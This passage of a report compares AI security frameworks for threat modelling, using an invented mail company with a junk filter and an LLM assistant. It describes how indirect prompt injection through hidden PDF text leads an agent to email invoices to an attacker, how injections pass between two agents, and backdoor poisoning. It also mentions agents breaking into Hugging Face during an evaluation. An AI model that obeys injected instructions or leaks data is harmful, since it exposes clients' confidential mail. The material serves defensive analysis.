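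For data leaks, OWASP adopts a test known as the lethal trifecta and refers readers to Willison for it. An agent can leak sensitive data to an attacker when three conditions hold together:

- **Data:** text that the attacker controls reaches the model. Anyone can email the mail company.
- **Access:** the model, or an agent connected to it, can reach sensitive data. The assistant searches the company's mail.
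- **Send:** the system can get data out to the attacker. The assistant can send replies.

If the company removes any one of the three, this kind of leak is no longer possible. The assistant needs the first two to do its job, so the ability to send is the obvious one to remove. OWASP counts links to outside images as sending, as well as email, so the company has to block those links in summaries before it can say that the assistant cannot send. The test covers only leaks, and an injected email could still make the assistant delete appointments.

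OWASP's main design principle is to enforce limits in the surrounding system and not in the model's instructions, because an instruction such as "never email people outside the company" is text that an attacker can try to override. The OpenClaw attacks showed a similar weakness in approval settings that an agent's own configuration can switch off. OWASP also concedes that nobody can list every sequence of steps that an agent with many tools might take. A threat model of an agent is therefore incomplete, and monitoring and hard limits during operation have to make up for some of what it omits. According to OWASP, methods for testing whether those limits work are still developing.

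Contributors update the agent material in response to recent events. The contributors' page credits one person with adding an example from the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

### Choosing the threats that apply

Unlike ATLAS, the Exchange has a procedure to go with its catalogue. OWASP recommends that the team first draw how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, list the parts at each step, and give every part an owner or a supplier. The team then goes through a decision tree of twelve questions to determine which threats apply. The table applies the questions to the company's two models.

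| Question | Junk filter | Rented LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model generative? | No, so prompt injection drops out | Yes: direct injection by staff, indirect injection by email |
| Who trains it? | The company: poisoned data, tampering with the model | The vendor: a poisoned model from a supplier |
| Does the system add data to its input? | No | Yes: altered or stolen instructions, documents and memory |
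| Who runs it? | The company: tampering with the deployed model | The vendor, which the company has to check |
| Does it classify things? | Yes: evasion | No |
| Can it trigger actions? | Only in that a label can hide a message | Yes, so every successful manipulation does more harm |
| If so, can an action send data out, and is sensitive data within reach? | No | Yes to both: the lethal trifecta |
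| Does the company train it on sensitive data? | Yes: model inversion, leaks during development, perhaps membership inference | No |
| Does the system add sensitive data to the input? | No | Yes: retrieved mail can leak much as training data can |
| Does the company train it, and is it valuable or open to evasion? | Yes: theft of the model | No |
| Is the input sensitive? | Yes: leak of input | Yes: leak of input, at the vendor too |
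| Does it produce text? | No, only labels and scores | Yes: malicious code or links in the output |

Everyone should also consider resource exhaustion, whatever the answers. For the rented LLM, it could cause a large bill as well as slow service.

The question on theft covers whether a model is open to evasion as well as whether it is valuable, because an attacker can practise evasion in private on a stolen copy, as researchers did with their imitation of Proofpoint's email protection. The question on sensitive training data brings in membership inference only if a record's presence alone would reveal something. OWASP's example is a training set of criminals, where being in the set identifies a person as a criminal. The settlement letter also meets this condition, because its presence would show that the company had received it.

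A threat that applies in theory may still not matter. OWASP has the team ask how the attack could realistically happen and what harm it would do to this particular system. In OWASP's example, a patient who photographs a skin complaint for an automatic diagnosis normally has no reason to fool the model, but a patient might fake a skin disease to claim compensation from a restaurant. Judgements about motive depend on the analyst's imagination, so a threat model should record the reason for excluding each threat.

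Next, the team estimates the likelihood and impact of each risk. OWASP lists factors that affect likelihood, including the attacker's motive, opportunity and budget, the risk of getting caught, and data on past incidents. Unlike ETSI's older method, it doesn't give a formula for combining them. The team then decides whether to reduce each risk with controls, transfer it to someone else, avoid it by changing the plan, or accept it. It also assigns responsibility for each threat, checks that suppliers are doing their share, selects controls, and accepts whatever risk remains. The page mistakenly lists transfer learning as a way to transfer risk. Transfer learning means reusing a trained model for a new task, which doesn't shift risk to anyone.

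OWASP considers a system secure enough when the team can transfer, avoid or accept every risk it has identified, after adding controls where necessary. This rule is workable in a meeting, but it covers only the risks the team has identified. A team that missed the image link in the assistant's summaries could meet the standard with the leak still open.

An automated version, Threat Advisor, builds the threat model from the user's answers about a system. It requires a Google account, and OWASP says the data stays in the user's own Google workspace. A company should consider this before entering a description of its weaknesses, and someone should check the result against the questions by hand.

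### What a ready-made model rules out

Most organisations do not train their own LLM, so for them the questions on training and hosting remove much of the list. A company that only rents a model can drop these threats from its own work:

- poisoning of training data and tampering with the model in its own development environment;
- model inversion, membership inference and leaks aimed at training data of its own;
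- theft of a model that it developed;
- tampering with the deployed model, if the vendor also runs it.

If the company runs an open model on its own servers, tampering with the deployed model becomes a threat again. If it fine-tunes a vendor's model, it has training data to protect, so the threats of poisoning and tampering during development, leaks of that data and theft of the resulting model can return.

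Most of the dropped threats still exist at the vendor, so OWASP replaces them with supply-chain management, which means choosing a trustworthy vendor and asking for evidence of its controls. OWASP admits that vendors are usually not very open about these controls. The remaining options are to accept the risk, add extra protections or avoid that vendor.

OWASP suggests that anyone whose model runs at a vendor ask exactly where it runs, since a "private instance" may refer only to the interface and not to the model. It also suggests asking how long the vendor keeps data, what it logs, and whether it trains on the customer's input. OWASP notes that a court required OpenAI to retain its logs for a time, so a vendor may have to keep data longer than its own policy states. OWASP thinks training on customers' input is rare, and argues that secret training would come to light because there are ways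 to detect it. That argument is too reassuring for a company with clients' legal letters in its mail, because a contract that forbids such training is better protection than the hope that someone would notice.

The vendor's model has to read the input in clear text regardless of the contract, so the data leaves the company in readable form, as it does with hosted office software. OWASP makes the fair point that the vendor may protect the data better than a company of forty people could.

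Answering the questions can also rule out a threat. An LLM agent is open in theory to indirect prompt injection. But if the company is only worried about leaks of its data, and the system cannot send data to an attacker, OWASP says the company doesn't need to treat the risk. The reasoning is sound as long as both conditions are true, and someone has to recheck them whenever the system gets a new tool.

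### Privacy: duties as well as threats

The project still covers privacy, although the word is no longer in its name. OWASP's PDF edition discusses privacy under eight headings. The right-hand column gives invented examples from the mail company.

| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Use limitation and purpose specification | Clients wrote to the company to get work done. The company needs a justification for training a filter on their letters, and a stronger one if partners pay to use that filter. |
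| Fairness | The filter discards most mail in Portuguese, so some clients get worse service than others. |
| Data minimisation and storage limitation | The company keeps every question that staff put to the assistant, although it needs the logs for only a month. |
| Transparency | Clients do not know that an AI system reads their mail. |
| Privacy rights | A client asks the company to erase personal data that the filter has already learned from. |
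| Data accuracy | A summary wrongly states that a client has missed a payment. |
| Consent | A client agreed to one use of a letter and later withdraws that agreement. |
| Model attacks | A partner works out from the scores that a letter was in the training mail. |

Only the last example needs an attacker. In the others, the company itself is at fault, and it could be at fault even with perfect security. OWASP defines privacy as the security of personal data plus principles and rights that depend on the law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation has to respect those rights even if nobody attacks it, so privacy does not fit entirely into a list of threats.

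Accepting a risk is a normal outcome of OWASP's procedure. The mail company can reasonably accept that a few fake invoices will get past the filter, but it can't use the same procedure to accept that it will ignore requests for erasure. The legal duty to secure personal data does depend on the level of risk, so risk assessment applies to that duty. For the other legal duties, the threat model should state how the company complies, not how likely a breach is.

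Still, the duties and the threats belong in one document because they affect each other. A company that deletes old letters on time leaves less for an attacker to extract. If it trained on letters it had no right to use, a successful extraction is a failure of both privacy and security. Some duties are also easier to meet before anyone builds the system. The checklist in OWASP's *General controls* covers whether people will be able to see, correct and erase their data, whether the organisation may use the data for this purpose, and whether it really needs AI to solve the problem. Erasure is the clearest case, because the company can delete a letter from its archive in seconds but may have to retrain the filter to remove the letter's influence.

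Many organisations already carry out privacy impact assessments, which examine a planned use of personal data before it starts. OWASP's *AI Privacy* warns that these assessments may overlook typical AI risks, such as model inversion, membership inference, bias from the training data, and new errors that appear when a model keeps learning after release. For example, the company retrains the junk filter every month, so an assessment from the first month may no longer describe it.

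The Portuguese mail fits under the fairness heading, while ATLAS and Google's list have no clear place for it. OWASP does not treat it as a security matter, though. It makes the people who build the model and its data responsible for errors that happen without an attack, and advises security staff to learn security first. Several of its controls help with both errors and attacks. For example, least privilege and oversight would limit the harm if the assistant sent one client's contract to another, whether by mistake or because of an attack.

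### The Top 10 for LLM Applications and the agentic threat guide

People often confuse the Exchange with two publications of the GenAI Security Project. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition dates from August 2026, ranks the most serious risks in software built on LLMs to raise awareness of them. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, the first five are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, and the poisoning of data or models. The other five, in order, are unbounded consumption (runaway use of resources), misinformation, hidden context exposure (leaks of standing instructions and similar material), weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store documents for retrieval), and careless handling of the model's output. The list is short on purpose,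 and it has no entry for leaks of input data, according to the Exchange's own comparison. The mail system's junk filter isn't an LLM, so a threat model based on this list alone would miss half the system.

The 2026 edition is the first based partly on incident data. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that a vote among practitioners still determined 75% of the ranking, while 6,639 incidents from public databases determined the other 25%. Excessive agency (giving an AI system too much power to act) rose to third place because the vote and the data agreed. Misinformation rose two places because of the data, although voters had put it near the bottom.

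Prompt injection stayed first even though few recorded incidents involve it. OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", meaning that organisations work so hard to block injection that few successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the number would also be low if injection were less common than experts believe or if the databases recorded it poorly. Its first place therefore mainly reflects practitioners' judgement. This changes little for the mail company, because its assistant meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

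OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), subtitled *Threats and Mitigations*, covers threats that are new or different when an LLM plans and acts. The current version, 1.1, is from December 2025. It has seventeen numbered threats with suggested controls, sample threat models, and a decision path that starts with whether the agent works out its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. It supplements the AI Exchange and ATLAS, among others, and refers readers to them for general threats. The entry "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" applies directly to the mail company's main control, because it describes an attacker exploiting the limits of the person who approves the agent's actions. For example, someone who has already approved two hundred harmless replies that day may not read the next one closely.

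The agentic guide isn't a ranking, but the GenAI Security Project also published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in the same month. The LLM list refers readers to that Top 10 once a model has tools, memory and effects on other systems. Under the agentic guide's licence, anyone who adapts the guide must credit it and publish the result under the same terms. The Exchange's licence requires neither, though the project welcomes a credit or a link where possible.

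A citation to any of these lists needs its year because the numbering can change between editions. The December 2025 guide uses LLM03 for supply chain, as the 2025 list does, but in the 2026 list LLM03 is excessive agency.

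## How do the frameworks classify the same attack?

Each framework divides threats by a different principle, so one attack can fall under a single heading in one framework and several in another.

- **ATLAS:** MITRE sorts techniques by what the attacker wants at each stage.
- **ETSI's ontology:** ETSI describes a threat through relations, such as "threat agent enacts threat". For attacks on a model, it adds a rough division into attempts to make the model do, learn or reveal the wrong things.
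- **SAIF:** Google ties each risk to the components where it enters and to the party that can apply controls.
- **The AI Exchange:** OWASP combines the asset, the property that suffers and the point of entry. OWASP also groups the harms by three goals of the attacker: to disclose data, to deceive users or to disrupt operations.

Google's fifteen names include methods (Prompt Injection), weaknesses (Insecure Integrated Component) and outcomes (Rogue Actions). These three entries can all apply to one attack, and Google notes that prompt injection, poisoning and evasion can each lead to malicious actions by an agent. Recording every SAIF entry that fits is therefore better than looking for a single correct one.

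Kiribuchi and colleagues criticise the NIST taxonomy for similar overlaps. NIST divides attacks first by type of system (predictive or generative) and then by the attacker's objective. As a result, model poisoning has three identifiers, and the entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks with different objectives. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify attacks by technical method alone, which gives eleven types with much less overlap. But a company can't tell from the method what it could lose, so they have to link each type to its impacts separately. Some overlap seems acceptable when attacks are organised by goal, as long as the analyst expects it.

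### Poisoned training samples

Take the contractor who labels junk with an odd footer as ordinary mail, so that the retrained junk filter lets through any message with that footer. The closest entry in ATLAS is Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020). In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), its definition includes altered labels and manipulated feedback, so it also covers spammers who exploit the button staff use to correct the filter. To record the contractor's whole attack, however, an analyst needs five entries:

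1. AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002), because MITRE's description includes outside labelling services;
2. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), for the false labels;
3. Manipulate AI Model: Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), for the retrained filter;
4. Craft Adversarial Data: Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004), for the footer on a later message;
5. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), for the fake invoice that gets through.

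The same attack can look more or less well supported depending on which MITRE ATLAS entry a team cites. MITRE labels Training Data Poisoning as Realized, its highest maturity level, but labels Poison AI Model as only Demonstrated, even though it lists training on poisoned data as one way to poison a model. If a team cites only one of the two entries, it helps to say which.

Google's SAIF uses a single entry, Data Poisoning (DP), for attacks on training data that aim to degrade the model, skew its results or create a backdoor. But a backdoor in the design of the neural network falls under Model Source Tampering (MST). Two backdoors with the same effect can therefore fall under different risks, depending on whether the attacker changed the data or the design.

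OWASP's heading is "Data poisoning of train/finetune data". (All of the Exchange's headings in these comparisons are as of December 2025.) OWASP classes the attack as harm to the integrity of the model's behaviour. An analyst might look for it under training data, which the matrix also lists as an asset, but the entries there concern only leaks.

OWASP's guide is also inconsistent about spammers who poison the filter to make it block real invoices. Its definition of harm to availability covers this attack because it includes a model that misbehaves so as to disrupt normal operations. But its matrix lists poisoning only under integrity, and the one entry under availability is for attacks that exhaust the system's resources. The mail company should still record the lost invoices as a loss of availability.

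ETSI places poisoning under "learn" and, in its older threat tree, under manipulation, but gives it no identifier. The later message with the footer counts as a separate threat.

### A hidden instruction that makes an agent send data out

Suppose a stranger emails the mail company a PDF brochure with instructions in white text on a white background. The system stores the brochure in an archive that the assistant can search. A week later, an employee asks about unpaid invoices, and the assistant retrieves the brochure, follows the hidden instructions and emails the invoices to the stranger.

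| What happens | ATLAS | SAIF | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger hides the text | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | | |
| The brochure arrives and joins the archive | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093); RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | | Data poisoning, extended to retrieved documents |
| The assistant obeys the text | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Prompt Injection (PIJ) | Indirect prompt injection |
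| It searches the archive for invoices | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) | | |
| It emails the invoices | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Rogue Actions (RA); Sensitive Data Disclosure (SDD) | Data disclosure in model output, or model input leak |

The ATLAS entries change if the hidden text arrives another way. MITRE explains the boundaries in the entry AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), which it last revised in July 2026:

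- If the attacker plants the text in a data source that one of the agent's tools consults, AML.T0099 applies. If the text gets there through a public-facing application, such as email, AML.T0093 may apply as well.
- If the agent fetches the text directly from the attacker's own website, the entry may instead be Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078).
- If the tool itself is malicious and changes its own answer, the entry is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002).

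These distinctions are useful because the company would control each route differently, by checking stored documents, restricting web access or vetting tools. But MITRE's explanation does not distinguish AML.T0099 from RAG Poisoning, which also involves malicious text in a source the model searches. As a result, two careful analysts could reasonably choose different entries for the brochure.

In SAIF, the attack belongs to two components. Google describes prompt injection as inherent in the model, while rogue actions become possible when someone connects agents or plugins. Sensitive Data Disclosure fits less well, because Google defines it as disclosure "through querying of the model", and in this attack the employee asks the question while the stranger only waits for the email. Insecure Integrated Component would apply only if the search or email tool was itself flawed. Google notes that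 prompt injection is possible even when every connected component is secure.

OWASP's most direct entry for this attack is indirect prompt injection, which it classes as harm to the integrity of the model's behaviour. However, the company loses confidentiality, and OWASP has two headings for that loss. It tells teams to treat retrieved documents as if they were part of the training set, which leads to "Data disclosure in model output", but it also counts retrieved text as input, which leads to "Model input leak". A team that wants to report how many of its threats concern confidentiality should choose one of these headings beforehand.

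ETSI has no class for prompt injection, but an analyst can still describe the attack as relations, with the stranger as the threat agent and the archive as the asset with a weakness.

### Model extraction through queries

In this attack, a partner firm sends 50,000 messages to the junk filter and trains its own filter on the scores it returns. ATLAS has two entries for this, Exfiltration via AI Inference API: Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) and Create Proxy AI Model: Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001). MITRE describes the procedure in almost the same words in both.

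MITRE lists the two entries separately because it sorts attacks by goal. Extraction means stealing the model, for example to avoid paying for each query, while a proxy is a practice target for a later attack. The mail company cannot see the partner's goal in its query logs. Limits on queries would slow either attack, but a proxy also calls for checks that catch messages written to fool the filter, so the company should list both entries.

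Extract AI Model, membership inference and model inversion share a parent entry (AML.T0024) because all three get private information out through the same interface. A threat model that gives only the parent's number could therefore be referring to any of them.

SAIF has a single entry, Model Reverse Engineering (MRE), for both purposes. Google says the risk arises in applications that give users excessive access to the model, so it assigns the controls to the model's consumer. The mail company trained the filter and also runs the service that partners query, so it has to apply the controls. Google's interactive tour describes attackers who recover the model's weights, but the fuller description of the risk also covers the kind of copy the partner needs, which only imitates the model's answers.

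OWASP lists the attack as "Model theft through use", under the confidentiality of the model. In December 2025, OWASP told companies to prevent model theft if they regarded the model as intellectual property. It has since extended this advice to models open to evasion, so it now also covers attackers who copy a model to use as a proxy when preparing evasion attacks. ETSI's class "reveal" includes model theft but does not distinguish a copy made through queries from a stolen file.

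### The comparison table

The table compares thirteen attacks. "Direct" means a heading or definition in the framework describes the attack. "Partial" means the framework mentions the attack within a wider entry or has an entry for only part of it. ATLAS numbers begin with "AML.", which the table omits. ETSI has no numbered entries, so its marks refer to its three classes, its account of where attacks start and its older tree of threats.

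| Attack | ATLAS | ETSI | SAIF | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Direct: T0020 | Direct: learn | Direct: Data Poisoning | Direct: Data poisoning |
| Backdoor with a trigger | Direct: T0043.004, with T0018.000 | Direct: learn | Direct: Data Poisoning | Partial: Data poisoning |
| Tampered model from a supplier | Direct: T0010.003 | Partial: implementation stage | Direct: Model Source Tampering | Direct: Supply-chain model poisoning |
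| Evasion | Direct: T0015 | Direct: do | Direct: Model Evasion | Direct: Evasion |
| Direct prompt injection | Direct: T0051.000 | None | Direct: Prompt Injection | Direct: Direct prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | Direct: T0051.001 | None | Direct: Prompt Injection | Direct: Indirect prompt injection |
| Poisoned documents or agent memory | Direct: T0070, T0080.000 | None | Partial: Prompt Injection | Partial: Data poisoning |
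| Misuse of an agent's tools | Direct: T0053 | None | Direct: Rogue Actions | Partial: an effect of other attacks |
| Leak through an image link in the output | Direct: T0077 | None | Partial: Insecure Model Output | Partial: Model output contains injection |
| Model extraction through queries | Direct: T0024.002 | Partial: reveal | Direct: Model Reverse Engineering | Direct: Model theft through use |
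| Theft of model files | Partial: T0025 | Partial: reveal | Direct: Model Exfiltration | Direct: Model theft, development-time or runtime |
| Membership inference | Direct: T0024.000 | Partial: reveal | Partial: Sensitive Data Disclosure | Direct: Model inversion / Membership inference |
| Resource exhaustion | Direct: T0029, T0034 | Partial: denial of service | Direct: Denial of ML Service | Direct: Denial of model service |

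ATLAS has only one partial mark, for stolen model files. Its entry, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, covers any AI artifact that an attacker takes by ordinary methods, and refers the reader to ATT&CK for more. Google and OWASP have dedicated entries for stolen models, so a company mainly worried about its model weights will find the relevant entry more quickly there.

ETSI's "none" marks all concern language models or agents. Three of OWASP's four partial marks concern retrieved text, tools and output, and reflect OWASP's view that an agent mostly makes familiar attacks worse.

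Google's partial mark for poisoned documents has a different cause. Its definition of Data Poisoning covers only data used in training or retraining, and Prompt Injection covers only documents that contain instructions. A false but ordinary-looking price list in the archive would mislead the assistant without clearly fitting either definition. (Google's separate material on agents does mention poisoned documents.)

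### Where the frameworks draw their boundaries

A threat model based on any of the four frameworks could include a conventional attack such as the theft of an administrator password, but MITRE ATLAS gives the most detail on how the thief might proceed. It includes a selection of conventional techniques, such as OS Credential Dumping and Exploit Public-Facing Application. OWASP has broad entries for conventional attacks, mainly to remind readers to use other guides. Google mentions conventional software flaws where they give access to a model or its data. ETSI's older method was meant for ordinary systems.

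**Supply chain.** ATLAS is the most detailed here too. Its AI Supply Chain Compromise technique has six sub-techniques, covering hardware, software, data, models, container registries (stores of packaged software) and agent tools. Google covers most of these across several of its fifteen risks, but none is about tampered hardware. The sub-technique on agent tools is probably the most relevant to the mail company, since the assistant needs third-party software to send mail.

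**Privacy.** MITRE covers privacy only where an attacker extracts something. Google devotes four of its fifteen risks to personal or unauthorised data, including cases where the organisation itself is at fault. Google says the assistant can cause a privacy incident by correctly guessing a client's politics, but it treats a wrong guess as a factuality problem. This distinction is questionable because a false claim about someone's politics can also harm them, and OWASP includes accuracy among its privacy principles.

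**Harmful content.** MITRE lists LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) as a separate technique from prompt injection, and an attacker can also achieve it by changing the model's weights. Google treats a jailbreak as one type of prompt injection. OWASP largely leaves the system's owner to judge how serious harmful content is, asking whether a company would mind if a user tried to make the model say something offensive and then took offence. Only staff use the mail assistant, so this threat can probably go near the bottom of its list.

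**Misuse of AI against others.** Suppose a fraudster clones a director's voice to ask staff for a payment. ETSI covers this because it counts AI as a possible attacker. MITRE also covers it, under Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001). MITRE gives this entry its lowest maturity label, Feasible, although the description cites real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A team that filters out entries with this label would miss an attack that criminals already use. OWASP excludes such cases. Google mentions using a model to write phishing emails, but only as an example of insecure output.

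Google's SAIF includes accidents under several risks. Its entry on Model Evasion, for example, mentions a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads because of normal wear. ATLAS and OWASP's matrix deal with attacks, and ETSI's ontology discusses only a few mistakes by users. SAIF is therefore a good starting point for a team that wants one list for attacks and accidents.

### Why the numbers of entries cannot be compared

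ATLAS has 101 techniques, OWASP's matrix has eighteen entries, and Google presents fifteen risks. The larger count doesn't mean that ATLAS covers proportionally more.

Many of MITRE's techniques are steps that do no harm by themselves, such as Search Victim-Owned Websites, while Google's risks are mostly whole problems. The brochure attack takes seven entries in ATLAS and three in SAIF, but it is a single attack. An analyst who counted entries would wrongly conclude that the company faces more than twice as many threats under ATLAS.

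Entries also differ greatly in breadth. OWASP's entry for conventional attacks on the running system covers any asset and any harm, so it arguably includes hundreds of ATT&CK techniques. MITRE's Citations sub-technique covers only attacks that make an answer look trustworthy by manipulating the sources the model cites.

Finally, the number of techniques in a framework can change even when the attacks it covers haven't. MITRE used to list publishing poisoned datasets and publishing poisoned models as separate techniques. It has since made them sub-techniques of one new technique, which lowers the count by one although both attacks remain. In March 2026, MITRE also divided Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker runs up the victim's bill, into three sub-techniques. Two of them, one for numerous queries and one for expensive queries, describe methods that are also in the parent technique's description.

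Comparing the frameworks fairly requires taking a list of attacks drawn up independently of them and looking for each attack in each framework.

### Do published mappings still match?

A mapping is a table that gives the equivalent entries in two classifications. It can save a team a lot of work if it is up to date. The guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues, published in 2025, matches its attack types to 22 different entries in ATLAS. In the July 2026 file, nine of these have the same number and name. Another eight have the same number and differ only because MITRE now writes "AI" where it used to write "ML". The other five have changed more:

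| Number in the 2025 mapping | Name in the 2025 mapping | In ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0018.000 | Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model | Manipulate AI Model: Poison AI Model |
| AML.T0018.001 | Backdoor ML Model: Inject Payload | Manipulate AI Model: Modify AI Model Architecture |
| AML.T0019 | Publish Poisoned Datasets | Now AML.T0115.000, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets |
| AML.T0020 | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning |
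| AML.T0058 | Publish Poisoned Models | Now AML.T0115.001, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models |

The two moved entries cause little trouble because anyone who looks up the old numbers will find them missing from the current file. The change to AML.T0018.001 is easier to overlook because the number still exists. Kiribuchi and colleagues use it for code injection, but MITRE now uses it for changes to a model's layers and operations. The closest match for malicious code in a model file is now Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), which MITRE created in April 2025. A team that relied on the old number could check the model's structure and never scan the file for malware.

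Some matches are still correct but no longer the most precise. The mapping pairs energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that require unusual amounts of computation, with Cost Harvesting and Craft Adversarial Data. Since March 2026, Cost Harvesting has had a sub-technique, Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), which describes these inputs directly. Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) also fits when the aim is to stop the system rather than increase its costs.

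Kiribuchi and colleagues also list five attacks that they did not find in ATLAS: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer (an attack that flips bits in memory chips). ATLAS now partly covers at least two of them. Property inference means learning something about the training data as a whole, such as what share of the company's mail concerns lawsuits. The ATLAS entry for membership inference now covers this as "global characteristics of the data". The LLM Jailbreak entry mentions fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, though ATLAS has no technique named for it.

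Even an up-to-date mapping may not work in both directions. Kiribuchi and colleagues match both data poisoning and evasion to Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031), so a reader who starts from that number can't tell which attack another team meant. It would help to state whether two mapped entries are equal, one contains the other, or they only overlap. CoSAI's November 2025 mapping of the SAIF risks needs the same check against the current file.

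MITRE's cross-references can be wrong too. An entry from June 2026 on stolen browser cookies refers to Steal Web Session Cookie as AML.T0103, but in the July file that number belongs to Deploy AI Agent. A threat model should therefore give each entry's name as well as its number, so a reviewer can notice when the two no longer match.

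## How much do the frameworks miss?

Nobody knows how many threats the frameworks miss in total, because nobody has a complete list of threats to check them against. What researchers can measure is coverage, the share of some chosen list *L* for which a framework *F* has an entry:

coverage = (number of threats in *L* that *F* includes) ÷ (number of threats in *L*)

The result depends on *L* as much as on *F*. Published studies have used another framework, incident databases, research papers or threats suggested by a group of experts as *L*. Some have tested methods or people instead of the frameworks. Methods and people matter too, because a threat can be in the catalogue and still be left out of the finished threat model.

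### ATLAS cases against the OWASP Top 10

In *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications using directed content analysis, which sorts material into categories chosen beforehand. They call the alignment "substantial but uneven" and name three kinds of gap.

Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS. The comparison used case studies, so ATLAS may still have techniques for these categories. Misinformation, for example, is one of OWASP's ten risks, but a model can mislead its users without any attacker, so even a thorough collection of attacks would contain few examples of it.

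Another gap is vulnerabilities specific to one modality, the type of material a model handles, such as text, images or sound. ATLAS covers AI of every kind, but a list for language models need not include the weakness that lets someone get past a face-recognition login with a doctored picture.

Finally, the OWASP list leaves out what attackers do to prepare, which ATLAS covers in two tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development. This omission matters more to a security team that wants to recognise an attack early than to the people who design the mail assistant, since they can't stop a fraudster from reading the company's website or renting a server.

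This is a short paper on emerging research, and the case studies it uses reflect what people choose to publish. If security companies like to demonstrate prompt injection, it will be common in ATLAS. The match with OWASP's top entry will then look strong whether or not criminals use prompt injection much.

### Threats from incidents and research papers

A larger study, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported harms) and 55 from research papers. It reports that several are missing from ATLAS, including ways to steal models through commercial LLM services and new methods of automated jailbreaking.

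The twelve incidents are missing only as case studies. Foundjem and colleagues searched the database for attacks and got 254 results. They found 18 that used tactics or techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left twelve. Incidents chosen this way can't reveal a missing technique, because each had to match a known one to be included.

One of the twelve is Tek Fog, an app reportedly used in India to hijack social media trends and inactive WhatsApp accounts. Foundjem and colleagues describe it with four existing techniques. One of these is the use of a pre-trained model, which they include because the app "may use" a model such as GPT-2, so the role of AI in this incident is partly a guess.

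The 55 threats from papers are a better test of ATLAS, but they depend on automated extraction. Foundjem and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 4,820 articles returned by a search. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, to extract attack techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of development from the retrieved text.

A sample of this size is adequate for estimating what share of papers discuss poisoning, but much less suitable for finding rare threats. The sample contains about 6% of the articles, so a threat described in only one article had a 94% chance of being left out. A threat described in ten still had a roughly even chance of being left out. The literature therefore probably contains more than the 55.

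Extraction errors can also make a known attack look new. Foundjem and colleagues report an accuracy score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.87 for their system after GPT-4o reviewed its uncertain answers, but that score is for labelling 200 known software vulnerabilities, not for extracting threats from papers. Two security professionals also checked tags and agreed closely, but those tags recorded where in a system each vulnerability sits.

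The worked example contains an error. GPT-4o's log includes the claim that a category numbered IMP-T1645 "exists in ATLAS", and the system treats this as a successful check. ATLAS technique numbers begin with AML.T, so the number can't be right. This is a good reason to check each claimed gap against ATLAS by hand, though it doesn't prove that any of the 55 threats is wrong.

Such a check removes some of the gaps. ATLAS has an entry for extracting a model through queries and a general entry for jailbreaks, which would cover automated ones. Whether these attacks count as "missing" depends on how finely one categorises attacks.

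A finer division of attacks is useful when it changes the defence. Foundjem and colleagues describe attacks that repeatedly ask a model to compare options and use its preferences to improve the next attempt. These attacks need only the model's text replies, so hiding its confidence scores to slow attackers down would give little protection. An analyst who saw only the word "jailbreak" might not realise this.

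The study also used an old version of ATLAS, which had 52 techniques, about half the present number, and case studies up to 2024. MITRE may have closed some of the gaps since then.

### Does ATLAS still lack attacks between agents?

A more specific complaint is that ATLAS doesn't cover attacks that move from one agent to another, or how an attacker controls an agent after taking it over. The first part was fair in September 2025. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, according to MITRE, including Command and Control but not Lateral Movement. Version 5.1.0, released that November, had 16, including Lateral Movement, according to Vectra AI.

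MITRE has continued to add agent techniques. Vectra AI lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" and "Escape to Host" among the February 2026 additions. Zenity, which helped write the first large batch of agent techniques, also contributed to the AI Service API entry (AML.T0096).

The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS lists three techniques under Lateral Movement, so the broad complaint is out of date. To test the narrower complaint, suppose the mail company splits its assistant into two agents. One summarises strangers' messages, and the other reads the summaries and sends replies. A fraudster's email makes the first agent copy an instruction into its summary, and the second agent follows it.

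An analyst can record this attack with existing ATLAS entries. Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) applies to both agents, because the fraudster's text reaches each of them in material that it reads. The last step is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053). If the instruction travels through a shared memory, the entry on poisoned agent memory (AML.T0080.000) also applies.

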